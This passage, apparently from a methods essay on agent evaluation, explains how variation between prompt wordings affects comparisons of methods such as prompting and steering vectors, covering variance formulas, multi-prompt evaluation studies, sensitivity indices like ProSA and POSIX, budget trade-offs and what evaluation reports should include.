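The standard deviation is therefore 12.1 points, three times B's true lead of 4 points. If the measured lead follows a bell curve centered on the true lead, it falls below zero, and the worse method wins, 37% of the time. With ten wordings and 20 runs of each, the standard deviation falls to about 5.7 points and the worse method wins 24% of the time.

| Wordings per method | Runs per wording | Standard deviation of the difference | Worse method wins |
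|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 12.1 points | 37% |
| 1 | Unlimited | 11.3 points | 36% |
| 10 | 20 | 5.7 points | 24% |
| 200 | 1 | 4.5 points | 19% |

Even the last design leaves a considerable risk of error, because 200 runs are too few to detect a 4-point lead reliably. It also never repeats a wording, so it can't separate wording variance from noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which deals with tests scored by model judges, uses three runs per combination to separate the two. The paper puts the smallest detectable difference between two systems at about 1.96 times the standard deviation of the difference. In the invented comparison, this is 24 points with one wording and 11 with ten.

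The usual error bars don't account for variation between wordings. For A, a standard 95% interval based on 200 runs of one wording extends about 6 points either way, but it would contain A's true average across wordings only about 54% of the time. With 2,000 runs of the same wording, the interval would be narrower and would contain that average only about 20% of the time.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a milder version of this effect in real data. Three model judges, each with five versions of the judging prompt, compared pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Because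 the judges also varied, wording alone didn't cause the shortfall.

### Sharing wordings between methods

If both methods use the same wordings, part of the wording effect cancels, as it does when two models receive the same prompt. What remains is the interaction, the part of the effect that is specific to each method. If a clear sentence helps both A and B by 6 points and B by another 2, the 6 points cancel and the 2 remain. If σ_i² is the variance of the interaction for each method, then

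variance of the difference = 2σ_i²/W + (run variance of A + run variance of B)/(W × R)

If 80% of the wording variance in the invented example is common to both methods, the interaction variance is 12.8 instead of 64. The worse method then scores higher in 28% of comparisons with one shared wording and 20% with ten. Sharing wordings takes no extra effort, but several are still needed because the interaction's effect on the comparison shrinks only as W grows.

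The benefit also depends on how similarly the methods respond, and 80% may be optimistic even for two models given the same prompt. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, tested 15 open models with 100 prompt templates and found that the best templates were not consistently the same across models. A prompt and a steering vector may have even less in common. A team can still build the vector's contrast prompts from the same paraphrases, and should at least give both methods the same tasks, because task difficulty then cancels in the same way.

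With shared wordings, the team subtracts A's compliance rate from B's for each wording and treats the ten differences as ten observations. Their average is B's estimated lead, and their standard deviation divided by √10 is the standard error of that lead, which already includes both the interaction and the noise. Treating the 200 runs as independent observations would make the interval too narrow.

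### Where multi-prompt evaluation came from

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argued for testing models on many versions of an instruction, when most benchmarks used a single template for each task. They had GPT-3.5 generate an average of more than 175 paraphrases per task, using three methods, and a person checked each one. They then tested up to 16 open models on 25 tasks. For 15 of the tasks, they found two valid paraphrases that produced model rankings closer to opposite than to identical.

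In a study by Mizrahi and colleagues, about 90% of the generated paraphrases were valid for one set of tasks and 84% for the other. Removing the invalid ones barely changed the rankings of models, so the researchers suggest that manual checking may be unnecessary. That is reasonable with 200 paraphrases of a simple word puzzle, but checking matters more with ten paraphrases of an agent's specification. If each has a 90% chance of being valid, there is a 65% chance that at least one is invalid, and each invalid one would make up a tenth of the data.

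Messing gives an example of how much one bad prompt can matter. Across four prompts for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before the answer. Messing excluded that prompt. Keeping it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of uncertainty due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

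### Evidence from agents

Few studies have measured these variances for agents. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* notes that most work on sensitivity to phrasing covers single-turn tasks, and that studies of agents have mostly varied other things, such as the interface. The large analyses that come closest vary the scaffold, the software that manages an agent's steps and tools and usually supplies its system prompt.

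*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 runs from nine agent benchmarks, along with a smaller dataset. It scored how reliably each benchmark ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for model rankings meant to hold across scaffolds.

Adding tasks did little to close this gap. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, for the same reason that unlimited runs of one wording don't help. A scaffold affects the ranking only if it helps some models more than others. Most benchmarks had only two scaffolds and none had more than three, so the individual estimates are very uncertain. Scaffolds also differ in much more than wording.

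Messing treats scaffolds as prompt variants and analysed 17 models and six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The benchmark's published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When Messing included variation between tasks and scaffolds, no pair was clearly separated.

Estimates of the effect of wording itself differ widely. According to Messing, *Brittlebench* (2026) attributes nearly half of the variance in performance to changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. It ran each version once, so it treats this figure as an upper bound that may include noise. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) drew 25 responses to each paraphrase and attributed about 16% of the variance to phrasing, 38% to the user's intended meaning and 46% to variation among repeated responses.

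Messing's 2.7% for MMLU is much lower, but it is wording's share of the uncertainty in an average over 200 questions, and most of that uncertainty came from the choice of questions. With thousands of questions, the choice of questions would add less uncertainty while wording added the same amount, so wording's share would grow. A team therefore can't reuse a variance estimate from another benchmark and has to estimate its own in a pilot.

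### Average, worst or best wording

The claim determines which wordings to test and how to summarise the results. An average over wordings is right for a general claim that one method works better than another, or for a product whose customers write their own instructions. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend averaging for developers presenting a new model.

The worst case matters when a single failure is serious or when the people writing the instructions have little experience. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the 5% quantile, the score that only 5% of wordings fall below, to measure what users unfamiliar with prompting might get. It is a better measure than the lowest observed rate, which, like the spread, depends heavily on the number of wordings and runs. But estimating a low quantile takes a large sample. The lowest of ten randomly drawn wordings lies at about the 9th percentile on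 average, so ten wordings are too few to estimate the 5th well.

A firm that will tune one prompt and then keep it should compare the best tuned version of each method, because it isn't generalising to other wordings. Once it has chosen its prompt, running that prompt hundreds of times is the right way to measure compliance.

The team has to choose the wording before the comparison, though, and on separate tasks. In the invented example, suppose a team tries ten wordings of method A with 20 runs each and reports the highest success rate. On average, that rate would be nearly 90%, but the chosen wording's true rate would be only about 78%, because the top result usually owes something to luck. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise testing the chosen prompt on new samples. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), which studies when small models are good enough for parts of an agent's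 work, fixed its main prompt in advance and used three neutral paraphrases only to check robustness. It argues that picking the best phrasing afterwards would measure the search for a prompt rather than the model.

The three targets can produce different winners. In a rhyming task, Mizrahi and colleagues found that Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B shared the highest best-prompt score, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 across all paraphrases. They also propose a combined score for products that need both:

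combined score = best × [1 − (best − average)]

Falcon's would be 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. The formula is a convenient convention, and someone who cares more about robustness could reasonably give the gap more weight.

### Sensitivity indices

*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single index of sensitivity to wording, called PromptSensiScore. It is the absolute difference in score between two prompts, averaged over every pair of prompts for a task and then over all tasks. If an agent handles a $480 order correctly under seven of ten wordings, 21 of the 45 pairs contain one success and one failure, so the score for that task is 0.47. Because the differences are calculated within each task, the index detects changes that cancel out in an overall average.

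Zhuo and colleagues treat scores below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness, but their models always chose the most probable next token. The threshold doesn't suit agents whose results vary between identical runs. An agent that complied in 70% of runs under every wording would score 0.42 from noise alone, because two independent runs would disagree 42% of the time. A team should calculate the same index for repeated runs of identical text and subtract it from the score across wordings.

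Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure changes in probability instead of correctness. For prompts x₁ to x_N with the same intent, and the response y_j that the model gave to x_j, their index for one set of prompts is

ψ = [1/(N(N − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|

Lⱼ is the length of the response in tokens. The fraction compares the response's probability under another wording with its probability under the wording that produced it. If swapping the wording makes a 20-token response e⁴ (about 55) times less likely, that pair contributes 4/20, or 0.2. POSIX is the average of ψ over all sets of prompts.

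The index can detect a model that gives a different wrong answer to every wording, which accuracy would miss, and a change in confidence when the answers are identical. But it requires the model's token probabilities, and Chatterjee and colleagues tested it on eight open models. It also doesn't measure compliance, since a harmless change in phrasing and a forbidden order can both make a response less probable.

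*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) points out that a weak model can have low sensitivity, because a task it fails under every template has zero variance. The paper therefore also reports sensitivity separately for the tasks that the model solves under at least one template. For the purchasing agent, a compliance rate should accompany any sensitivity index, because an agent that breaks the spending limit under every wording would score as perfectly consistent.

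### The objection of cost

Testing ten wordings instead of one sounds ten times as expensive, but the invented comparison used 200 runs per method in both cases. What costs more is writing and checking the wordings. If preparing one wording costs as much as k runs, the most precise design for a fixed budget uses

R = √(k × σ_r²/σ_w²)

runs of each. In the example, the run variance is about 30 times the wording variance. If a checked paraphrase costs as much as ten runs, the best choice is about 17 runs per wording. Repeating one wording 200 times would be best only if a new one cost as much as 1,300 runs.

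Messing found similar savings on MMLU. For the same budget, asking every question three times with one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding more questions and then more prompts. In a safety test, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full design at 120 times the cost reduced it by only another 5%.

A team can also avoid testing every wording on every task. PromptEval, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, works in four steps:

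1. It tests a small share of all combinations of template and question, chosen so that each template and each question appears about equally often.
2. It fits a model in which the log-odds of a correct answer are the template's quality minus the question's difficulty.
3. It uses this model to predict the results of the untested combinations.
4. It averages the observed and predicted results for each template, which gives an estimated distribution of scores across templates.

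On MMLU, this method estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about as many evaluations as testing two templates in full. Estimating extreme quantiles took more data than estimating the median. The method assumes that a good template raises the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. That may be wrong for agents. A cautious wording could prevent forbidden orders but also block permitted ones, so a team should model the two kinds of order separately.

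Testing a small number of wordings can help show that a problem exists, but it can't give a precise estimate of the problem's size. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests models that score robots' actions, found that a modest number of paraphrases revealed most of the contradictions that larger sets did. But with ten wordings, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

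The objection is strongest for fine-tuning, because testing a new wording of the training examples means training the model again. A team that can do only one training run should present its result as a finding about that trained model, not about fine-tuning in general. Wording can still affect the result even if the team doesn't test other wordings, as SteerScope's sensitivity score showed for prompting.

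### What to report

Another team can repeat a comparison, and judge how far it generalises, if the report includes:

1. The full text of every specification, contrast prompt and judge prompt, with its position in the context, and the training examples for any fine-tuned model. One representative wording isn't enough, because a single clause about the output format can change the result.
2. How the authors made and checked the paraphrases, including who or what wrote them, what the checkers were asked, how often they disagreed, and which versions the authors rejected and why.
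3. The tuning effort for each method: how many prompts, steering strengths or training settings the authors tried, on which tasks, and whether they made the final choice before seeing the test results.
4. The exact versions of the model, scaffold, tools and scorer, with the date, the sampling settings and the results of the scorer checks.
5. The compliance rate for each wording, the number of runs behind it, and an interval that includes variation between wordings. If an interval covers only repeated runs of one wording, the report should state this. Messing recommends reading such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.
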